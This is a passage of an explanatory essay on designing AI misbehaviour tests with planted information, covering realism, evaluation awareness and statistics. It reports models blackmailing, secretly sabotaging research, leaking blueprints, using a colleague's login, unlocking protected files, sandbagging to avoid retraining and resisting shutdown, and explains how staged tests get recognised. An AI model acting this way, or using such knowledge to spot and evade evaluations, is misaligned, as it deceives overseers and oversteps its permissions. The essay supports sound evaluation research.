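Gemini 3.1 Pro's results also show that a model can suspect a test and still misbehave. In the research sabotage scenario, it voiced suspicion of a test in 12 of 20 runs, more than any other model, and was the only one that often hid its interference. It did so in 7 of the 12 runs with stated suspicion and in 4 of the 8 without. These runs are too few to tell us much about whether suspicion made secret sabotage more or less likely. The model may also have recognised the test in runs where it did not say so.

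The overall rate of bad behaviour in a test doesn't show whether the model's suspicion raised or lowered it. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model suspects a test in half of all runs and commits blackmail in 30 per cent of all runs. If it always behaves well when suspicious, it must commit blackmail in 60 per cent of the other runs, but if it commits blackmail only when it suspects the scenario is fictional, it never does so in the others.

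The same uncertainty affects good results. Newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 in the investigation of the July incident, but XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and the Institute disagree about whether the improvement came from better training or from awareness of the evaluation.

### When the material suggests the act

Planted information can also give a model an idea it would never have looked for, even if the model has no suspicion. Anthropic calls this a "Chekhov's gun" effect, after the playwright's rule that a gun on the wall in the first act must go off later. A real inbox is mostly clutter, but the blackmail prompt put the shutdown, the affair and the deadline close together. A model that has learned from stories and exam questions may treat every detail as something it should use.

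The control runs are some evidence against a simple version of this explanation, since no model used the affair when it had no motive to do so. But those runs also lacked most of the plot, and without a conflict, the affair does not suggest much about what is supposed to happen next. A stricter control would keep the threat and the affair but bury both among hundreds of irrelevant messages.

The results of the leak scenario are compatible with the idea that suggestion matters. An email in that scenario asked for the blueprints outright, so the model did not have to think of leaking them, and every model leaked them at least occasionally. Llama 4 Maverick, which did not blackmail Kyle when given the same standard prompt as the others, leaked the blueprints in 44 per cent of runs. Qwen3-235B resorted to blackmail in 9 per cent of runs and leaked the blueprints in 76 per cent. However, a leak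 to a company with the same goal may also have seemed less wrong than blackmail, and the scenarios differed in other ways.

Any suggestion is stronger when the alternatives are removed. Anthropic left the models one course of action, and the affair was the only information that helped them take it, much as Ghifiardi put a fake key where the agents' task would lead them. The blackmail rate therefore shows how models used compromising information that Anthropic gave them, and is much weaker evidence of whether they would have searched Kyle's email for it.

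### Starting from real work

Researchers have tried to reduce all of these problems by making tests more realistic. For planted information, the most informative attempt is Lim and Neo's *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026). They took 100 real sessions in which programmers had worked with a coding agent and cut each one off partway through, so that the model under test started with a history of real work. A language model then continued each session by writing the user's messages and the results of the agent's commands.

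One of their three situations involves a planted credential. The user asks the agent to submit some code, the system rejects the agent's own login, and a nearby file contains a named colleague's valid login. In another, a file the agent needs to edit is locked. In the last, the user only asks questions, and the researchers check whether the agent changes anything anyway.

To measure realism, Lim and Neo used a test much like the one that Bowen and colleagues proposed for decoys. A language model compared a continued session with a different, genuine one and had to pick the more realistic. It picked the continued session 42 per cent of the time. It picked the original sessions 43 per cent of the time in the same test, so continuing them had barely reduced their realism. It picked scenarios that a model had invented from scratch only 29 per cent of the time.

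The models under test rarely voiced suspicion. In 900 runs, none said it was being tested, and five made remarks that the researchers classed as uncertain. The rate in the original sessions was one in 100. These counts include only explicit remarks, however, and the figures for Claude Opus 4.6 show that a model's silence is weak evidence that it suspects nothing.

In this more natural setting, the models used the colleague's login in only 1 to 6 per cent of runs. In one of those runs, DeepSeek V4 Pro reasoned that "switching accounts might be risky", but switched anyway and submitted the code under the colleague's name. These rates are far below the 96 per cent for blackmail, but the difference can't be attributed to realism, because the models, temptations and pressure also differed. Lim and Neo compared how realistic the continued and invented scenarios were, not how often models misbehaved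 in each, so the effect of realism on behaviour remains unknown.

Realistic tests did not always produce low rates. The models got around the locked file in 87 to 94 per cent of runs, often by changing its permissions as if repairing a fault. When Lim and Neo repeated these runs with an explicit project rule against editing or unlocking protected files, GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro never got around the lock, while Kimi K3 still did so in 13 of 100 runs. Most of the apparent defiance had therefore come from models that did not treat the lock as a prohibition, much as a legitimate agent may use a stray key in good faith.

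The rate for the colleague's login is low partly because, in some runs, the agent never ran a command that would have revealed the login. The model that wrote the simulation was instructed to keep things natural, so it did not draw attention to the bait. Those runs count as good behaviour, although the agent had no opportunity to misbehave. Lim and Neo accepted this to keep the simulation realistic. The experimenter faces the same problem as a defender who hides a decoy so well that no intruder finds it.

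## Designing an experiment with planted information

A defender whose decoys go unnoticed can plant more of them or make them more tempting, because one touch is enough to raise the alarm. If an intruder has an independent 20 per cent chance of touching each decoy, ten decoys will catch the intruder 89 per cent of the time (1 − 0.8^10). An experimenter who puts ten temptations in every run and counts the runs in which a model takes at least one will also get 89 per cent, even though the model takes each one only 20 per cent of the time.

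Bait that is excellent for catching intruders can therefore be poor for measuring a model's tendencies. Suspicion is also a bigger problem in an experiment. If an intruder avoids a decoy, the defender misses one detection, but if a model avoids planted information because it suspects a test, the run is recorded as ordinary good behaviour and distorts the data. Accessing the bait is also weaker evidence of bad intent in a model than in an intruder, since the model may not know that the item is off limits.

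Bayes' rule still applies with a model as the subject, as does the distinction between noticing an item, wanting it and suspecting it. An experimenter can also put the same model through every version of an experiment, because a model normally remembers nothing from earlier runs. In *On the Design and Execution of Cyber-Security User Studies* (2011), Ben Salem and Stolfo explain that researchers would ideally do the same with people. They could not do so with the students who played thieves in their study, because the students would have known their way around the computer the second time.

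### Decide what the number should describe

How often a model misuses passwords in real work depends on how often it has an opportunity, how often it notices the opportunity, and how often it then acts. An experiment with planted information mainly measures how often the model acts once it has noticed. The frequency of opportunities has to come from records of real work. For example, if a model sees a colleague's login in one of every 1,000 sessions and uses it in 5 per cent of those, it will misuse a login about once in 20,000 sessions.

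Some agents in Lim and Neo's test never saw the planted item, so the experimenter should record whether the model saw it in each run. If a model sees a planted login in 40 of 100 runs and uses it in four, the rate is 4 per cent of all runs but 10 per cent of the runs in which the model saw the login. Both figures are worth reporting.

The quantity also determines how many runs the experiment needs. Ben Salem and Stolfo complain that many security researchers skip this calculation. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference between rates of 6 and 18 per cent, an experimenter needs about 110 runs of each version. If the rates are 6 and 9 per cent, each version needs about 1,200 runs.

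### Plant something that real workplaces contain

A model can recognise a planted item just as an intruder can recognise a decoy. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model starts with a 10 per cent estimate that it is in a test. If an unprotected administrator password appears in half of all tests but only one real session in 1,000, finding one should raise that estimate to 98 per cent. An item that appears in half of all tests and one real session in 20 should raise it only to 53 per cent.

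The experimenter should therefore count how often such items occur in real projects, and note where people leave them and what surrounds them. The sample has to be broad enough that no single workplace dominates it. Lim and Neo found that a random draw of 100 coding sessions would have taken about 31 from a single project, so they allowed at most four sessions per project and ended up with 41 projects.

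Some planted information is implausible wherever the experimenter puts it. Gerson Kroiz and Aditya Singh (2026), in *How to design environments for understanding model motives*, describe a number-guessing game whose code revealed where the answer was stored. Some models often read the answer instead of guessing. No competent tester would leave the answer there by accident, so the models may have thought that finding it was part of the puzzle.

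The planted item should also not come with instructions for misusing it. In another of Kroiz and Singh's tests, a model had to describe every file in a folder, including a note from an earlier copy of the model. The note warned that reporting certain files would lead to retraining and told the model to leave them out. A model that left them out may have wanted to avoid retraining, or it may have just followed the note's suggestion. Kroiz and Singh prefer a scenario in which a model drafting an email to investors finds that the company's product is used for mass surveillance, and nothing in the files suggests what to do about it.

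### Change one thing at a time

An experimenter can test four versions of a planted login to separate the effect of its value from the effect of how easy it is to find. The login opens either a test database or the payroll system, and it sits either in a file the model must read for the task or in a nearby folder. Comparing the two logins in the same place shows the effect of value, and comparing the same login in both places shows the effect of ease of discovery.

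Other versions help explain why a model used the item. *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) uses seven simulated work tasks, each with an approved procedure and a shortcut. In one, an agent has to stop a cloud service from slowing down when its team's budget runs short. The shortcut is to take credits from another team without the finance department's approval. Ten models attempted every version of every task three times, giving 210 runs per version.

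| Version | Runs in which the model took the shortcut |
|---|---|
| Shortcut forbidden, approved procedure works | 4 of 210 |
| The same, with the task described as critical | 4 of 210 |
| Shortcut forbidden, approved procedure blocked | 37 of 210 |
| Shortcut permitted and useful | 17 of 210 |
| Shortcut permitted but useless | 1 of 210 |

The useless shortcut tests whether models use a shortcut merely because it is there, and here they hardly ever did. The permitted shortcut shows how often they take one when no rule forbids it. They did so in only 8 per cent of those runs, so the low rate in the top row is weak evidence that they were following the rule. The models usually had no need to break a rule because the approved procedure worked. Blocking that procedure is a much better test of whether they follow the rule, though it also makes the situation less ordinary.

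An experiment should also include a version with nothing planted. Some runs may look like misuse because the scoring program made a mistake or the model obtained access in another way. If 2 per cent of runs without a planted login are scored as misuse, a rate of 3 per cent with a planted login is only weak evidence that the model used it.

Testing only one scenario can also give misleading results. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues counted 86 cases of models taking shortcuts across all their versions, and three of the seven tasks produced 73 of them. An experimenter who used only one of the other four might have concluded that almost no model takes shortcuts. The cases were also concentrated in a few models, with two Gemini models producing 57 of the 86.

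### Make sure the model understands the task

A model may appear to misbehave because it has misread what the user wants. Kroiz and Singh repeated a well-known test in which a model reads that it will not be deployed, and will lose some of its abilities, if it scores above 50 per cent in arithmetic. DeepSeek R1, which could score nearly 100 per cent, scored 50 per cent or less in about 60 per cent of runs. Its written reasoning suggested that it thought the user wanted it deployed and was therefore asking for a low score, although the scores alone look like an attempt to protect itself.

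The researchers removed the sentence about deployment and marked the passage about consequences as not meant for models. Deliberate-looking failures fell to between 4 and 7 per cent, about as low as when the model had a reason to do well. In OpenAI's o3, similar changes reduced them from 31.6 per cent to zero. Kroiz and Singh conclude that confusion fully explained the behaviour. This conclusion is slightly too strong, because a model that sees a passage marked as not for models may disregard the threat as well as the supposed request. A cleaner test would keep the threat prominent and state plainly that the user wants the highest possible score.

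### Tune the scenario without measuring the tuning

Realistic scenarios often produce no misbehaviour. Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026), in *Propensity Inference*, typically saw none in the first versions of their tests at the UK AI Security Institute, so they adjusted the tests until some appeared. Defenders do the same when they try out decoys, which is harmless, but in an experiment it can produce a spurious effect.

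Suppose an experimenter tries 40 versions of a scenario in which a model faces replacement, running each version 20 times. The true rate of misbehaviour is 5 per cent in every version. By chance, the worst-looking version will almost certainly show at least three cases in 20, or 15 per cent. The experimenter picks that version, removes the threat of replacement and runs it again. The rate falls back towards 5 per cent, so the threat seems to have caused the misbehaviour.

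The simplest protection is to discard the runs used for tuning and collect new ones for both versions. When tuning, Järviniemi and colleagues also tested each change on randomly chosen models and combinations of conditions, rather than on the conditions they expected to produce the most misbehaviour. They then independently varied 12 features of 11 scenarios, including threats, conflicting goals and the amount of irrelevant material, and collected 628,653 runs from 23 models.

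Adding irrelevant material cannot be assumed to make a test neutral. Anthropic's models misbehaved more in the cluttered versions, Meta's misbehaved less, and Google's hardly changed. Järviniemi and colleagues say that their precautions make comparisons between conditions more trustworthy, but do not show that the results would hold in natural settings.

### Have someone sort staged runs from real ones

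*The safe to dangerous shift is a fundamental problem* argues that alignment tests are reassuring only if the model cannot reliably tell them from real use. To check this condition, an experimenter can use Bowen and colleagues' decoy test, which asks a judge to tell a staged record from a real one.

Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, applied this to Petri, an Anthropic tool in which one language model invents a situation and acts it out for the model under test. In their scenarios, a coding agent was told to fix a program that could not pass its tests, without changing the tests. The judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, mistook the staged record for the real one 4.6 per cent of the time. This rose to 32.8 per cent when the researchers supplied real instructions, tool descriptions and program code.

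Real materials did not make up for an implausible plot. In a scenario where a model could prevent its own shutdown, the figure stayed near zero with real materials alone. Rewriting the story raised it to 15 per cent, and adding the real materials as well raised it only to 19.3 per cent. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* likewise found that evaluation awareness depended on whether the task was plausible rather than on how realistic the scenario was. Experimenters should therefore make the story plausible before refining details such as file names.

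The judge should also compare real records with one another. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to mistake real conversations for tests when they contained harmful requests, and it sometimes confidently labelled ordinary coding sessions as tests. If the real records are all harmless, a judge can find the staged one just by looking for misbehaviour. Lim and Neo avoided this by including ten real sessions with misbehaviour among the 30 they used for comparison.

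The judge needs to be at least as good at spotting fakes as the model under test. Kissane and colleagues found that models differed greatly in how well they spotted staged records. People who do the relevant work can also help, because they know what a real office or code base looks like, but a model may spot a fake that they miss.

In the same study, however, Claude Sonnet 4.5 cheated about as often in the more realistic versions as in the originals. Suspicion may never have affected its behaviour, or the improved scenarios may still have been too easy to recognise.

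### Measure suspicion in several ways

*Measuring non verbalised eval awareness* describes a way to estimate how much suspicion a model leaves out of its written reasoning. The experiment used a model with an implanted habit of adding type hints (labels for kinds of data) to its code when it believed it was being evaluated. When the model mentioned a test, the experimenter generated new answers until it no longer did. About half of these answers still had type hints. This small, simple experiment suggests that removing remarks about tests may leave much of the suspicion in place.

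Direct questions can help if they come after the behaviour of interest. Ben Salem and Stolfo recommend a questionnaire at the end of a study to find out whether participants guessed its purpose. An experimenter can ask a model the same thing, but should also ask it about real sessions, since it may mistake some of those for tests.

Researchers cannot assume which way suspicion will shift the results. According to *Improving audit realism with inference time compute*, Claude models misbehave more when researchers reduce their evaluation awareness, but in some other models lower awareness goes with less concerning behaviour. *Verbalised evaluation awareness in language models* reports negligible to small differences between answers with and without stated suspicion, across eight models with publicly available weights and four question sets.

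To find the direction for a particular model, the experimenter can add a notice about testing to randomly chosen runs, much as in the blackmail experiment. *Value Leakage* (2026) used such a notice in a study of whether models' own values distort their answers, and the notice greatly reduced the distortion in almost every model.

### A worked example

In a hypothetical example with invented figures, an experimenter tests how often a model uses a colleague's login. The blatant version puts the login in a file called "admin_passwords.txt", the middling version puts it in a configuration backup, and the subtle version puts it in an old error log that the model has to read. The experimenter runs each version 200 times, and the model sees the login in every run.

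| | Blatant | Middling | Subtle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicious runs | 120 | 50 | 10 |
| Of these, used the login | 12 | 3 | 0 |
| Unsuspicious runs | 80 | 150 | 190 |
| Of these, used the login | 48 | 33 | 12 |
| Raw rate | 30% | 18% | 6% |
| Rate without the suspicious runs | 60% | 22% | 6.3% |
| Possible rate if no run had been suspicious | 24–84% | 16.5–41.5% | 6–11% |

The experimenter wants to know how often the model would use each login if it never suspected a test. In the blatant version, 48 of the unsuspicious runs ended in misuse, but nobody knows what the model would have done in the other 120 runs if it had not suspected a test. The rate could be anywhere from 24 per cent (48 out of 200), if none of those 120 would have ended in misuse, to 84 per cent (168 out of 200), if all of them would have.

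Even 20,000 runs in the same proportions would leave this range at 24 to 84 per cent, because the uncertainty comes from suspicion rather than chance. Chance matters more in the subtle version. Allowing for it widens the range from 6–11 per cent to roughly 3.5–16 per cent, which more runs would narrow.

Dropping the suspicious runs gives a misuse rate of 60 per cent for the blatant version, but that figure could be too high or too low. Using it assumes that the model would have behaved the same way in both groups of runs if it had never become suspicious. If it became suspicious in the runs where it was being careful, and would have left the login alone anyway, 60 per cent is too high. If it asked whether the login was a trap only when it was seriously considering using it, many of the dropped runs would have ended in misuse, and 60 per cent may be too low.

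An extra experiment that adds a notice about testing can narrow the range. If the notice sharply reduces misuse, it is reasonable to assume that suspicion never causes this model to misuse the login. The 12 suspicious runs that ended in misuse would then have ended the same way without suspicion, and the bottom of the range rises from 24 to 30 per cent, the raw rate. The assumption would be wrong for a model that sometimes misuses the login because it treats the situation as a game.

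Suspicion the model doesn't state widens the range again. If the model was suspicious in 20 of the 80 runs counted as unsuspicious, and used the login in none of those 20, the top of the blatant range rises from 84 to 94 per cent.

The three versions would give different rates even if experimenters knew exactly when a model was suspicious, because each version offers a different temptation. A file of administrator passwords offers more access than a single login in an error log, and its name makes that obvious. A model might use the file and ignore the login without suspecting either. The subtle version's 6 per cent therefore doesn't show how often models would take the blatant bait if they suspected nothing.

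To combine the results into one figure for real work, the experimenter has to know how often each situation occurs there. If 90 per cent of the logins that agents come across resemble the subtle version, 9 per cent the middling and 1 per cent the blatant, the weighted range is about 7 to 14 per cent. The estimate for the blatant version is very uncertain, but it hardly affects this range because such finds are rare.

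### What extreme scenarios can show

Showing that a behaviour is possible does not require all this effort, because one clear case is enough, as it was with blackmail. Such a demonstration can also serve a public purpose. Willison (2026) quotes a member of Anthropic's alignment team who said the blackmail exercise was meant to give policymakers results "visceral enough to land with people".

Dropping suspicious runs is also much less of a problem here. In *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents*, Das, Tay and colleagues (2026) studied whether an agent given a harmful goal could pass it to a later agent through saved notes. They discarded every run in which a model mentioned being tested, and called this conservative. It was conservative for their purpose, because stated suspicion cannot explain the successes that remained. They say their claims are about whether this can happen, not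 how often it does.

With subtle bait, by contrast, an experiment may miss rare acts. If a model misuses a login once in 1,000 opportunities, an experiment with 200 runs has only an 18 per cent chance of detecting it. Raising that chance to 95 per cent would take about 3,000 runs. An experimenter who sees no misuse in 200 runs can conclude with 95 per cent confidence only that the rate is below about 1.5 per cent. For a model with a million such opportunities a year, that could still mean up to 15,000 misuses.

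Järviniemi and colleagues showed that thousands of runs are practical when each is short, but they are not always practical when an agent has to work for hours. Even with that many runs, they saw no misbehaviour from many models in particular scenarios. An experimenter can instead begin with an extreme scenario that produces the behaviour, then restore the features of ordinary work one at a time, such as an honest way to finish the task or a manager who answers email. New runs at each stage will show how quickly the behaviour becomes rarer. If it disappears, the experimenter still has to report how many runs support that conclusion.
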